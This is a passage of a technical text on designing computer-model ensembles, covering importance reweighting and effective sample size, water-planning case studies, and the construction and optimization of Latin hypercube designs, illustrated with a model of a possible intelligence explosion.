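A uniform design on a linear axis places runs at a density of 1/1.60 across the whole range of g_ν. Tadepalli's log-normal has a density of 1.08 at the baseline of 0.92, so a run there gets a weight of 1.73. The weight falls to 0.11 at the top of the range, so a baseline run counts about 15 times as much as a run there. Weighting both growth rates this way lowers the share of runs that meets the efficiency condition from 70 to 57 percent. This differs slightly from 56 percent because the box cuts off 5 percent of the log-normal distribution, half at each end.

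Reweighting saves new model runs, but it makes the existing ensemble less precise because some runs now count for very little. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size of 1,000 weighted runs ranges from 1, when one run has all the weight, to 1,000, when all runs have the same weight. When the inputs are independent, the fraction kept after reweighting is roughly the product of one fraction per input. Reweighting a uniform design to Tadepalli's distributions keeps about 71 percent for g_ν, 81 percent for g_h, 87 percent for k, 97 percent for g_R, and all of the sample for s and σ. So 1,000 uniform runs would be equivalent to roughly 490 direct draws, a modest loss for an ensemble that people who reject those distributions can also use.

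### When reweighting fails

Reweighting cannot help where the design has no runs. If a critic thinks efficiency grows at 0.09 a year but the sampled range starts at 0.42, there are no runs near the critic's value to reweight. This is another reason to err toward wide ranges.

It also fails when the new distributions are much narrower than the design in several inputs at once. If later measurements confined each of the six inputs to a fifth of its range, only about one run in 15,625 would fall within the new ranges, and an ensemble of 5,000 would probably contain none. With dozens of inputs, even mild narrowing in each one leaves almost no usable runs. The analyst then has to run the model again with a design closer to the new distributions.

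The effective sample size does not always reveal such trouble. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to the number of runs multiplied by the variance of an estimate from direct draws and divided by the variance of the reweighted estimate. Statisticians usually can't compute those variances, so they use an approximation that depends only on the weights. According to *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), this approximation assumes that the squared distance of the outcome from its average is unrelated to the weights.

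That assumption can fail badly for a rare outcome. Suppose 1,000 runs have similar weights and an effective sample size of 900, but the outcome of interest occurs in only three of them. The estimate of its frequency then depends on those three runs. Elvira and colleagues stress that the same weighted sample can be good for estimating one quantity and disastrous for another, even though the formula gives the same effective sample size for both.

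The formula also never returns less than 1, however poor the sample. It therefore cannot detect an estimate with infinite variance, whose true effective sample size is zero, and Elvira and colleagues call this a major defect. The derivation also assumes independent draws, whereas a space-filling design places its points in relation to one another. For such a design, the formula gives only a rough warning of a poor sample, and the analyst should also check how many runs with the outcome have substantial weight.

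### A test on the Colorado River

Reweighting answers the objection only if analysts use it, and many studies report sensitivities directly from the uniform design. Quinn, Hadjimichael and colleagues (2020) tested how much the design matters in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* "Scenario neutral" is the water planners' term for studying policies across plausible futures without assessing how likely those futures are. Quinn and colleagues argued that such studies still assume particular ranges and treat the inputs as uniform and independent, even though people and rivers affect one another.

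They modeled the part of the Upper Colorado River Basin that lies in the state of Colorado, where hundreds of rights holders compete for limited water and the law gives older claims priority. They ran the analysis with four experimental designs:

1. Scenario-neutral samples of the hydrologic inputs, centered on recent history.
2. Scenarios informed by climate projections.
3. Scenarios informed by reconstructions of the river's distant past.
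4. Scenario-neutral samples wide enough to span the other three designs.

For each design, a variance-based sensitivity analysis, a type of method that includes Sobol' indices, identified which hydrologic changes mattered most to each user. Both the sensitivities and the ranking of users by robustness differed between designs. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that the distribution of shortages among users and the choice of factors to monitor could vary starkly. Planners use these sensitivities to decide what to monitor, so choosing the wrong design might lead them to watch the wrong warning signs.

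The fourth design is the widest, but that does not make its results conclusive, because an input can dominate across a very wide range and matter little within the part that history or climate models support. Reed, a co-author of the study, concludes that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems, and that analysts should explore the choice of experimental design too. According to Eos, the team advises planners to work with several competing hypotheses about the future climate.

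McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, found more reassuring results for choosing between policies. The choice of futures greatly affected the robustness values but had relatively little effect on the ranking of policies. The team used the Lake Problem, a standard hypothetical case in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. They sampled its five uncertain inputs in several ways, calculated each policy's robustness under each set of futures, and compared the resulting rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

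The two results are compatible. A harsher set of futures can lower every policy's score without changing which one is best, even as it changes the ranking of the inputs. But one hypothetical lake is weak evidence that policy rankings generally hold across different sets of futures. McPhail and colleagues cite an earlier airport-planning experiment in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive plan over a narrow range of future demand but worse over a wider one. Checking a ranking under two or three different designs or sets of weights takes little work compared with building the model.

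### Which decisions need probabilities

Some decisions can be made without probabilities. If one option does at least as well as the others everywhere in the box, its advantage does not depend on how likely each point is. Probabilities are also unnecessary for claims about whether an outcome can occur and what would prevent it. In Tadepalli's model, for instance, a cap that keeps efficiency returns at or below 1 rules out an SIE however fast capability improves.

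Whether such a cap would be worth its cost depends on how likely an SIE is without it and how much harm it would avoid. Judging an option that gains in some futures and loses in others, such as insurance, flood defenses or most regulation, requires probabilities of some kind.

A decision maker may need to know only whether a probability is above or below a threshold. Sriver and colleagues studied whether the Port of Los Angeles should protect a container terminal against extreme sea-level rise at its next upgrade, which would add 1 percent to the upgrade's cost. They gave the well-understood part of sea-level rise a probability distribution. For the deeply uncertain inputs, such as a sudden acceleration from melting ice, they used a space-filling design of 500 points. They then looked for the futures in which protection would be worth its cost and worked out how likely those futures would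 have to be to justify the spending.

Their cost formula shows how such a threshold arises. If flooding forces the port to rebuild τ years into a terminal's lifetime of L years, protection saves a fraction e^(−dτ) × (L − τ)/L of the upgrade cost, where d is the discount rate. With a rate of 5 percent, a lifetime of 60 years and flooding in year 30, the saving is about 11 percent. If the only other possible future has no such flooding, spending 1 percent of the upgrade cost on protection is worthwhile when the chance of flooding exceeds about 9 percent, so the port's managers can disagree about whether that chance is 15 or 40 percent and still make the same choice.

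Sriver and colleagues also carried out a full probabilistic analysis and got similar investment recommendations. They note that treating a well-understood input as deeply uncertain requires more runs and a more complicated analysis, while the opposite mistake can produce a policy that fails in futures nobody examined. When a model takes little computing time, as the SIE model does, this difference favors covering the ranges evenly first and adding weights when a decision requires them.

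## Building a Latin hypercube sample

Independent random draws do not cover a range evenly. If an analyst draws ten values between 0 and 1, on average three or four of the range's ten equal slices stay empty. A Latin hypercube sample (LHS) of N runs divides each input's range into N equal slices and places exactly one run in each slice. With two inputs and eight runs, the sample looks like eight rooks placed on a chessboard so that none can attack another. The name comes from the Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and every column.

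### The construction

To build a sample of N runs for a model with d inputs:

1. Cut each input's range into N equal slices and number them from 1 to N.
2. For each input, shuffle the numbers 1 to N, independently of the other inputs. Write the shuffled lists side by side as the columns of a table, so that each row gives one slice per input.
3. In each row, pick a point inside the listed slices, either at random or in the middle.
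4. Convert the points to the units of the inputs.

With the range of each input first scaled to run from 0 to 1, steps 1 to 3 amount to

u_ij = (π_j(i) − U_ij) / N

where π_j(i) is the slice number of input j in run i, and U_ij is a random number between 0 and 1. For an input with bounds a and b, step 4 is x = a + (b − a)u on a linear axis, or x = a(b/a)^u on a logarithmic one.

Setting every U_ij to 0.5 puts the points at the midpoints of the slices. *Monte Carlo Extension of Quasi-Monte Carlo* (Owen, 1998) traces this version to work by Patterson in 1954. Chalom and Prado use midpoints in *Parameter space exploration of ecological models* (2015) because midpoint and random placement have very similar statistical properties. Random placement has the small advantage that an average over the runs is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions.

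The order of the runs does not matter, so one can sort them by the slice number of the first input. Each of the other d − 1 columns then has N! possible orders, which gives (N!)^(d−1) different midpoint designs. With five runs, there are 120 designs for two inputs and about 25 billion for six.

Probability-weighted sampling changes only step 4. The analyst passes each u through the inverse of the input's cumulative distribution function, x = F⁻¹(u), where F(x) is the probability that the input is at most x. The slices then have equal probability instead of equal width. For example, the five midpoints for g_ν, the growth rate of efficiency in the SIE model, are 0.58, 0.90, 1.22, 1.54 and 1.86 on a linear axis. Under Tadepalli's log-normal distribution, they become 0.55, 0.75, 0.92, 1.13 and 1.54. An analyst can produce both designs from one shuffled table.

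### Five runs of the SIE model

The efficiency condition, g_ν > g_R, is simple to check by hand. The linear midpoints for g_R, the growth rate of research labor, are 0.691, 0.793, 0.895, 0.997 and 1.099. Suppose shuffling them gives the order 3, 5, 1, 4, 2.

| Run | Slice of g_ν | g_ν | Slice of g_R | g_R | r_E = g_ν/g_R | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 3 | 0.895 | 0.65 | Fails |
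| 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 5 | 1.099 | 0.82 | Fails |
| 3 | 3 | 1.22 | 1 | 0.691 | 1.77 | Holds |
| 4 | 4 | 1.54 | 4 | 0.997 | 1.54 | Holds |
| 5 | 5 | 1.86 | 2 | 0.793 | 2.35 | Holds |

The condition holds in three of the five runs, or 60 percent, while the true share of the rectangle is 70 percent. A different shuffle could change only one of these results. The three runs with g_ν at 1.22 or more always pass, since no midpoint of g_R is above 1.099, and the run at 0.58 always fails. The run at 0.90 passes if it is paired with one of the three lowest values of g_R. So 48 of the 120 possible designs give 60 percent and the other 72 give 80 percent. Five independent random draws are much less reliable. About a third of the time, all five meet the condition or at most two do.

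The average over the 120 designs is 72 percent, slightly above the true 70. Midpoints can introduce this kind of bias, which shrinks quickly as the slices get narrower.

### What the slices guarantee

A Latin hypercube sample covers the range of each individual input evenly. With six inputs, a thousand runs give each input a thousand different values, whereas a full grid of at most a thousand runs would allow only three levels per input. If the model depends on a single threshold in one input, the sample can locate that threshold to within about a thousandth of the input's range, even if the analyst doesn't know in advance which input it is.

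Gramacy's textbook chapter *Space-filling Design* adds that dropping some inputs from an LHS leaves a valid LHS in the remaining inputs. If two of the six inputs have no effect, the thousand runs still cover the other four without repeated cases.

This guarantee does not extend to pairs of inputs. In the five-run example, no run has both growth rates in their two lowest slices. That corner makes up 16 percent of the rectangle, and part of the boundary between success and failure runs through it.

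More runs make such gaps smaller, but the slices help less than one might expect. The capability condition in the SIE model tends to fail when the task-length index k and the substitution parameter σ are both low. Suppose an analyst makes 50 runs and wants at least one in which both inputs are in the lowest fifth of their ranges. An LHS always has ten runs with a low k and ten with a low σ, but there is still an 8 percent chance that no run has both, compared with 13 percent for independent random draws.

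Independent shuffles can also leave two inputs correlated by chance. The correlation in the five-run example is −0.3. Across all possible shuffles, the correlation between two columns of midpoints averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(N−1). The standard deviation is 0.5 for five runs, 0.1 for about a hundred and 0.03 for a thousand. When two inputs are correlated, an input with no effect can appear to matter because it varies with one that does.

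In the worst case, all the points lie along a diagonal, and the analyst cannot separate the effects of the two inputs. Two of the 120 five-run designs are diagonal. Such designs become very unlikely with more runs. *Space-filling Design* describes a program that drew ten-run samples until one was roughly diagonal, which took about 4.5 million attempts. Milder patterns are much more common, and analysts can reduce them by choosing among the possible shuffles instead of accepting the first one.

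### The burst pipe

The method got its name and its first theory from research on nuclear reactor safety. McKay, Beckman and Conover (1979), in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, wanted to learn about the distribution of a program's output when a single run might take hours on the fastest computers of the time. (Eglājs had proposed an equivalent technique in 1977.)

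Their test problem was a small program from the Los Alamos laboratory called SOLA-PLOOP. It simulates a straight pipe full of water that bursts and loses pressure, and returns the pressure over the next 20 milliseconds. The team varied four inputs, each spread uniformly over a range: the rate at which water turns to steam, a drag coefficient, the number of bubbles per unit of volume and the roughness of the pipe. They compared three ways of choosing 16 runs:

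- Random sampling draws all 16 points independently.
- Stratified sampling cuts each range in half, which divides the input space into 2⁴ = 16 boxes, and draws one point from each box.
- Latin hypercube sampling cuts each range into 16 slices and matches the slices at random.

They repeated each procedure 50 times to measure how much its estimates varied. All three gave about the same mean pressure on average, as expected. The LHS estimates of the mean had about a quarter of the standard deviation of those from random sampling, while stratified sampling gave a smaller improvement. With random sampling, the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of runs, so matching 16 runs of LHS would have taken about 256 runs. LHS was also clearly better at estimating the variance of the pressure, where stratified sampling did no better than random sampling.

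One program with four inputs can't show that such gains are typical, but McKay and colleagues also proved a more general result. If the outcome always rises or always falls as each input increases, an LHS estimate of its mean has a variance no greater than that of an estimate from a random sample of the same size. This is because two runs never share a slice, so when one run takes a high slice of an input, the slices left for the others are slightly lower on average. In a model of this kind, a run that raises the estimate therefore tends to be partly offset by runs that lower it. Drew and Homem-de-Mello note that Hoshino and Takemura later extended the result to models in which one input doesn't meet this condition.

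The SIE model satisfies the condition because raising g_ν, g_h, s, k or σ can cause an SIE but never prevent one, while raising g_R can prevent an SIE but never cause one. So an LHS of any size estimates the share of runs that end in an SIE at least as precisely as the same number of random draws.

### Additive effects and interactions

Stein (1987) showed in *Large Sample Properties of Simulations Using Latin Hypercube Sampling* that the size of the gain depends on how close the model is to additive. An additive model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, so the effect of changing one input does not depend on the others.

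Let σ² be the variance of the outcome over the whole input space. (This σ² has nothing to do with the substitution parameter in the SIE model.) The average of N random draws has variance σ²/N. For a large LHS, the variance is approximately

(σ² − σ₁² − σ₂² − … − σ_d²) / N

where σ_j² is the part of the variance due to input j alone. An LHS therefore removes the additive part of the variance and leaves the part due to interactions.

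The function x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1, is purely additive. In a five-run midpoint design, each input takes the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in some order, so the average of the sum is exactly 1, the correct answer, in all 120 designs. If the points are instead placed randomly within their slices, that placement is the only source of error, and the variance of the average is 1/N² of what N random draws would give.

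In the function (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), all the variance comes from the interaction. For any fixed value of one input, the outcome averages zero over the other, so neither input has an effect of its own. The average over the runs depends on how the shuffle pairs the values of x₁ and x₂. Because the shuffle is random, slicing the input ranges does not make that average more accurate.

Most models are somewhere in between. Owen gives the example of 30 + 20x₁ + 10x₂ − 16x₁x₂, which one can rewrite as

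41 + 12(x₁ − ½) + 2(x₂ − ½) − 16(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

The two middle terms have variances of 12 and 0.33, and the interaction has a variance of 1.78. The interaction accounts for 13 percent of the total variance, which is the share that remains in a large LHS.

| Function | Variance with 5 runs, relative to random draws | With 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 4% | 0.01% |
| 30 + 20x₁ + 10x₂ − 16x₁x₂ | 19% | 13% |
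| (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) | 123% | 101% |

As the last row shows, an LHS can be slightly worse than random draws. But Owen proved in 1997 that, for any model, its variance is at most σ²/(N−1), which is what random sampling would give with one run fewer. With a thousand runs, the variance is at most about 0.1 percent higher than with random sampling.

Each ratio σ_j²/σ² is a first-order Sobol' index, so an analyst who has these indices can predict how much Latin hypercube sampling will reduce the variance of an estimate. For the efficiency condition on linear axes, the indices are 0.75 and 0.04, which leaves 21 percent of the variance. With a thousand runs, the standard error of the estimated share falls from about 1.4 percentage points under simple random sampling to 0.7 under Latin hypercube sampling.

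The whole SIE outcome has stronger interactions, because an SIE requires both conditions at once. The six indices that Tadepalli reports add up to about 0.61, so a thousand LHS runs from the same distributions would be about as precise as 2,500 random draws. This gain matters little for a model that is easy to run 200,000 times, but it would matter a great deal if each run took an hour.

Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli (2011), in *Comparison of Latin Hypercube and Quasi Monte Carlo Sampling Techniques*, warn that LHS may be no better than random sampling for estimating averages over many inputs, because it spreads points evenly in only one dimension at a time. Stein's formula suggests that the benefit is limited by interactions between inputs rather than by their number. LHS would still help with a model that has a hundred inputs and few interactions, but not with one whose two inputs matter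 only in combination.

All these results concern averages, including shares of runs. They are much less informative about whether a design will find a small region where the outcome changes, which is often the purpose of an exploratory study, so the variance theory does not justify trusting a map of such regions.

The usual standard error, calculated from the spread of outcomes in one LHS, tends to be too large because it doesn't account for the precision gained from the slices. Owen describes a remedy for related designs that also works here, which is to draw several independent samples, such as ten of 100 runs each, and measure how much their averages differ. The combined estimate is usually a little less precise than one from a single sample of 1,000 runs, because each smaller sample has wider slices.

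### Dropping and adding runs

The analyst has to choose N before building the sample because N determines the width of the slices. Removing any run afterward leaves one slice of every input empty. If run 2 of the five-run example crashed, the sample would have no value of g_ν between 0.74 and 1.06 and no value of g_R above 1.05.

Filtering out implausible runs has the same effect on a larger scale. When Lempert and colleagues kept 2,278 of their 5,000 Wonderland futures, they emptied 2,722 of each input's 5,000 slices. Such narrow gaps do little harm if scattered at random. But a filter usually removes particular combinations, such as high birth rates with low death rates, so the surviving runs may cover parts of an input's range thinly, and their inputs may be correlated.

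CADET-Process, a software package for simulating chromatography, does not build a Latin hypercube sample when the inputs have to satisfy linear constraints. One can still be built if the inputs are redefined so that every combination of values within their ranges is valid, but Chalom and Prado caution that this can change how the original inputs are distributed.

Adding runs to an existing sample can leave it no longer a Latin hypercube. A sixth run in the example would narrow the slices of g_ν from 0.32 to 0.27. With random placement, two existing points on either side of an old edge may then fall into the same new slice, and no additional point can correct that. Combining two five-run samples doesn't produce a ten-run LHS either. If both use midpoints, they share the same five values of each input, so the ten runs cover each input no more finely than five did. Special algorithms can enlarge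 a sample by placing new points only in the empty parts of the old slices.

In *Exploratory ensemble designs for environmental models using k-extended Latin Hypercubes*, Williamson doubts that a second round of runs should cover the whole input space evenly. If the first round of runs with a climate model showed that half of the space produced only frozen planets, few researchers would want to use half of their remaining runs there.

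### How it became the default

McKay and colleagues designed Latin hypercube sampling (LHS) to estimate averages and distributions when the probabilities of the inputs are known, and it was used for exploration only later. Iman and colleagues published a program with a user's guide in 1980, and Sacks, Schiller and Welch (1989) counted LHS as part of the earlier research on designs for computer experiments. Statisticians then began to treat it as a starting point. According to *Designs for Computer Experiments*, their space-filling design is often the Latin hypercube that scores best on some measure of spread.

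Exploratory modelers mostly use the version with equal-width slices, which requires bounds but no probabilities. The RAND study of Wonderland used LHS in 2003, and later software made it the easiest choice. For example, it is the default for varying several inputs at once in TMIP-EMAT, an exploratory modeling toolkit for travel demand models. Williamson calls Latin hypercubes the most popular space-filling designs.

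A Latin hypercube sample works with any number of runs and inputs and takes a few lines of code. Owen's bound also means that it performs no worse than a random sample with one fewer run. These are good reasons to prefer it to random draws, but not to assume that a single unoptimized shuffle is the best available design, especially when the outcome depends on combinations of inputs.

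## Improving a Latin hypercube

The diagonal is the worst Latin hypercube that a random shuffle can produce. With five runs at slice midpoints, neighboring runs on the diagonal are only √2 slice widths apart. In the arrangement 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, used for the SIE model, the closest runs are √5 slice widths apart. Of the 120 possible designs, 14 reach √5 and none exceeds it, so a random shuffle has only a 12 percent chance of producing the best spacing.

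One can improve on a random shuffle by choosing a score for designs and searching for a Latin hypercube that scores well. Different scores measure different things, as four of the 120 designs illustrate. Each row of the table lists the slices of the second input in order of the first input's slices, with distances in slice widths.

| Arrangement | Smallest distance between runs | Largest gap | Correlation | Centered discrepancy |
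|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.41 | 3.54 | 1 | 0.139 |
| 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1.41 | 2.92 | 0 | 0.114 |
| 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 | 2.24 | 2.55 | −0.3 | 0.107 |
| 2, 5, 3, 1, 4 | 2.24 | 1.90 | 0 | 0.105 |

The two inputs are uncorrelated in the second design, although four of its five runs lie on a straight line. The third and fourth designs have the same smallest distance between runs, but the third leaves a larger hole in the corner where both inputs are low.

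### Distances between runs

The maximin criterion chooses the design whose two closest runs are as far apart as possible. With every input scaled to run from 0 to 1, it looks for the design that maximizes

min d_ij, where d_ij = √(Σₖ (x_ik − x_jk)²)

over all pairs of runs i and j. This protects against near-duplicate runs, which usually return near-duplicate outcomes.

The smallest distance is a poor guide for a computer search because it depends on a single pair of runs. Most changes to a design leave that pair alone, and the search can't tell whether they helped. Morris and Mitchell proposed a smoother score in 1995:

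φ_p = (Σ d_ij^(−p))^(1/p)

The sum covers every pair of points, and lower values are better. The closest pairs dominate the sum more as p increases. *Numerical studies of space filling designs* (Damblin, Couplet and Iooss, 2013) gives a bound on how far the smallest distance can fall below its maximum when φ_p is minimized instead. For 100 runs, the bound implies that the design with the lowest φ_p at p = 50 has a smallest distance of at least 84 percent of the largest possible. At p = 10, the bound guarantees only 43 percent.

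Lin and Tang (2022), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, report values of p from 5 for small designs to 50 for large ones. *Energy-aware frugal Bayesian optimization* (2026) uses p = 10 for the starting runs of an optimization.

The minimax criterion concerns the gaps instead. It minimizes

max over x of (min over i of d(x, x_i))

which is the distance from the worst-covered point x in the box to its nearest run. According to *Minimax and minimax projection designs using clustering* (2016), such designs minimize the worst-case error when a statistical model predicts the outcome at untried points. That is attractive for exploration, where the worry is a region nobody looked at. Unfortunately, the gap is expensive to compute, since the worst point could be anywhere. Damblin and colleagues consider a fine grid of test points impracticable beyond three inputs, and a geometric shortcut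 hard to use beyond four or five.

### Why maximin designs crowd the edges

Without the Latin hypercube restriction, maximin designs put many runs on the boundary of the box. Suppose an analyst has 64 runs for six inputs. Halving each range divides the box into 64 cells, and with a run at the center of each cell, the smallest distance between runs is 0.5. Moving every run outward to the nearest corner of the box doubles all the distances, so the corner design is better by the maximin criterion.

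The pull gets stronger with more inputs because more of the box is near its surface. The share of the box within a tenth of an input's range of the surface is 36 percent with two inputs and 74 percent with six.

The corner design tests each input at only two values, so it cannot locate a threshold between them. Like a grid, it also repeats runs when few inputs matter. If the outcome depends on only two of the six inputs, the 64 runs contain just four different cases.

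Statisticians often expect only a few of a model's many inputs to drive the outcome, which they call effect sparsity. In the SIE model, for example, the efficiency condition depends on only two of the six inputs. In such cases, what matters is the design's projection onto those few inputs, which is the pattern left after deleting the other columns. An analyst who doesn't know in advance which inputs matter needs a design whose projections are all good.

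Morris and Mitchell therefore searched for maximin designs only among Latin hypercubes, which have N different values for every input. The resulting maximin Latin hypercube spreads its points well over the whole space and along each single input, but not necessarily over pairs or triples of inputs.

### Scores that look at pairs and small groups

Centered discrepancy compares the share of runs in many boxes with the volumes of those boxes. It measures each box from the nearest corner of the input space and includes the projections onto every subset of inputs, so uneven coverage of a pair worsens the score. Writing z_ik = x_ik − ½ for d inputs, its square is

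(13/12)^d − (2/N) Σᵢ Πₖ (1 + ½|z_ik| − ½z_ik²) + (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Πₖ (1 + ½|z_ik| + ½|z_jk| − ½|z_ik − z_jk|)

The formula looks forbidding, but a computer needs only the coordinates of the runs to evaluate it.

Low correlation is a weaker requirement. A common score is the average of the squared correlations over all pairs of columns:

ρ² = 2 Σ_(i<j) ρ_ij² / (d(d − 1))

A low value keeps the straight-line effects of different inputs separate in a regression, but it does not ensure even coverage, as the arrangement 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 showed. Lin and Tang describe it as a stepping stone, because a space-filling design should have nearly uncorrelated columns, but a design with nearly uncorrelated columns may not be space-filling. Exactly zero correlation is impossible for some numbers of runs, including any that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, such as 10 and 50.

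Orthogonal arrays give a firmer guarantee for pairs. An orthogonal array of strength two is a table in which every pair of columns contains each combination of levels equally often. Tang showed in 1993 how to turn one into a Latin hypercube. Lin and Tang illustrate the method with nine runs and four inputs at three levels:

1. Take the array, in which each column contains three 1s, three 2s and three 3s, and each pair of columns contains all nine combinations once.
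2. In each column, replace the 1s with the slice numbers 1, 2 and 3 in random order.
3. Replace the 2s with 4, 5 and 6, and the 3s with 7, 8 and 9, in the same way.
4. Place each run inside its slices, as in any Latin hypercube.

Each input still uses all nine slices once. If we divide the square formed by any two inputs into nine equal boxes, each box now contains exactly one run.

A random Latin hypercube can leave the corner where the task-length index k and the substitution parameter σ are both low empty. With 25 runs, it has a 29 percent chance of containing no run with both inputs in their lowest fifths. Building the hypercube on an orthogonal array prevents this. A 25-run array exists for six inputs at five levels, and a Latin hypercube built on it always contains exactly one run in that corner for every pair of inputs.

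These designs also estimate averages more precisely, because Tang proved that they remove the variance due to pairs of inputs as well as single inputs. For the function 30 + 20x₁ + 10x₂ − 16x₁x₂, they eliminate the 13 percent of the variance that an ordinary Latin hypercube leaves, apart from a remainder that becomes negligible in large samples. Tang's theorem assumes a continuous function, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no outcomes.

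The main inconvenience is that the number of runs must be a multiple of the square of the number of levels. An analyst who planned 1,000 runs might use 961 (31²) instead, which covers each pair of inputs on a 31 × 31 grid. At the run sizes they allow, array-based designs seem a safe choice under other criteria too. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025) cites a 2022 result by Chen and Tang that justifies them under a broad class of distance, correlation and discrepancy criteria.

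### MaxPro

Joseph, Gul and Ba (2015), in *Maximum projection designs for computer experiments*, wanted to protect projections of every size at once. They began with a distance that gives each input a weight between 0 and 1 for its importance. Since nobody knows the weights beforehand, they averaged a score like φ_p over all possible sets of weights. With the exponent set to twice the number of inputs, the average has a simple form. This led to the MaxPro criterion, which minimizes

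ψ = {(1 / (N(N − 1)/2)) Σ_(i<j) 1 / Πₖ (x_ik − x_jk)²}^(1/d)

Ordinary distance adds the squared differences between two runs, while MaxPro multiplies them. Suppose two runs differ by 0.5 in each of six inputs, and a change to the design shrinks the sixth difference to 0.001. Their distance falls only from 1.22 to 1.12, which barely affects the maximin criterion, but their term in the MaxPro sum grows 250,000-fold. If two runs share a value of any input, the MaxPro score is infinite.

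A good MaxPro design therefore has N different values of every input, and no two of its runs nearly coincide in any projection. The score takes no longer to compute than one that ignores projections. *Lattice-based designs possessing quasi-optimal separation distance on all projections* (He, 2017) pursues the same goal by rotating regular lattices instead of searching for a design.

### Searching by swaps

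No formula gives the best design for most combinations of runs and inputs, and there are far too many Latin hypercubes to check them all. Damblin and colleagues regard generating a thousand and keeping the best as rather inefficient. The usual alternative is simulated annealing, which improves one design through many small changes:

1. Start with a random Latin hypercube and compute its score, such as φ_p.
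2. Pick a column at random and swap two of its entries. The design remains a Latin hypercube, since each slice is still used once.
3. Recompute the score.
4. If the score improved, keep the swap. If it got worse by an amount Δ, keep the swap anyway with probability e^(−Δ/t), where t is a number called the temperature.
5. Repeat, gradually lowering t, and remember the best design found so far.
6. Stop after a fixed number of swaps, or when the search no longer accepts any.

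Three swaps in the second column turn the diagonal design into the best of the five-run designs in the table. The smallest distance doesn't change until the last swap, but φ_p (with p = 10) improves with each one.

| Second column | Smallest distance | φ₁₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.41 | 0.81 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1.41 | 0.79 |
| 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2, 5, 3, 1, 4 | 2.24 | 0.52 |

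Step 4 lets the search escape from designs that no single swap can improve. At a temperature of 0.01, the search accepts a swap that worsens the score by 0.02 about 14 percent of the time, but at 0.001 it almost never does. Cooling too quickly traps the search in a mediocre design, and cooling too slowly wastes time. The enhanced stochastic evolutionary algorithm (ESE), a popular variant, can raise the temperature again when progress stalls.

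Each swap affects only two runs, so in a design of 1,000 runs, a program needs to recompute only 1,996 of the 499,500 distances. The difficulty is the number of swaps needed. With 50 runs and five inputs, Damblin and colleagues usually needed about 15,000 swaps with ESE to push the smallest distance above 0.5. Pushing it above 0.56, which is 12 percent higher, took 350,000 swaps, about 23 times as many.

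For very large designs, *Optimized and regularly repeated lattice-based Latin hypercube designs for large-scale computer experiments* (2025) restricts the search to designs built from regular lattices and changes one input at a time. This method usually reaches a local optimum with far fewer operations.

The search can also fail without the analyst noticing. Williamson used a standard maximin function in R to generate 40-run designs with two inputs. The designs' φ₅₀ values ranged from about 9 to 45, while another package achieved 6.8 for a design that also had to meet extra restrictions. An analyst should compute the score of the finished design rather than assume that a maximin function has produced a good one.

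### How the designs compare

Damblin and colleagues tested how well optimized Latin hypercubes cover pairs of inputs. They built designs of 100 runs for 2 to 54 inputs, five per setting, and examined every two-input projection. Designs with low centered discrepancy covered pairs more evenly than random Latin hypercubes did, even with 54 inputs. Maximin Latin hypercubes lost this advantage beyond about ten inputs, although they had the best spacing in the full space. Designs with low centered discrepancy came second on spacing, and the team recommended them overall.

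Joseph and colleagues compared MaxPro with other designs for 5, 10 and 20 inputs and reported the case of 100 runs and ten inputs in detail. They judged each design by its worst projection onto each number of inputs. The maximin Latin hypercube had the best spacing across all ten inputs, but MaxPro had better spacing once one was removed. Neither had clearly smaller gaps. MaxPro had a much worse centered discrepancy than a design optimized for that measure, though restricting MaxPro to Latin hypercubes removed much of the difference. The worse discrepancy did not greatly concern Joseph and colleagues because they wanted to approximate a model's outcomes rather than average them.

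More recent work suggests that the weakness matters. Vořechovský and Mašek (2026), in *Uniform maximum projection designs for computer experiments*, generated 10,000 MaxPro Latin hypercubes for each setting and counted how often runs landed in each part of the box. The designs consistently placed too few runs in the corners, and some cells never received one. This biased the averages computed from the designs, and repeating the procedure with new designs does not remove the bias. When five-input designs were projected onto two to four inputs, MaxPro designs estimated the average of a test function less accurately than random Latin hypercubes did.

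Their remedy, uMaxPro, treats each input's range as a ring, so that a value near the top is also close to one near the bottom. If two runs differ by Δ in some input, the score uses the smaller of Δ and 1 − Δ. Over 500 repetitions with two to five strongly interacting inputs, uMaxPro gave unbiased averages, with smaller errors than either MaxPro or Halton, a standard low-discrepancy sequence. It also beat MaxPro on a simulation of stresses in concrete, but there its error fell no faster than random sampling's as runs were added. *Robust designs for Gaussian process emulation of computer experiments* (2025) instead addresses MaxPro's uneven coverage by adding a correction term to the criterion.

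A design that undersamples the corners of the input space is seriously flawed for exploratory modeling. In the SIE model, it would tend to understate how often the capability condition fails.

Spreading points more evenly doesn't always produce better predictions. Many analysts use an ensemble to fit a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of a slow model. A common type, the Gaussian process, predicts the outcome at a new point from the runs around it, and fitting it requires estimating how quickly outcomes change with distance. *Space-filling Design* reports that Zhang, Cole and Gramacy found cases in which maximin and Latin hypercube designs led to worse surrogates than purely random ones, especially when a few initial runs were meant to guide later ones. Designs with a controlled mix of short and long distances between points did better.

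Vořechovský and Mašek think a moderately optimized design is enough for most engineering problems, as long as it has no gross clusters. That fits the figures on computing effort from Damblin and colleagues, where a short search gets most of the improvement. A long search is hard to justify unless each model run takes a very large amount of computation.

### Designs that grow in batches

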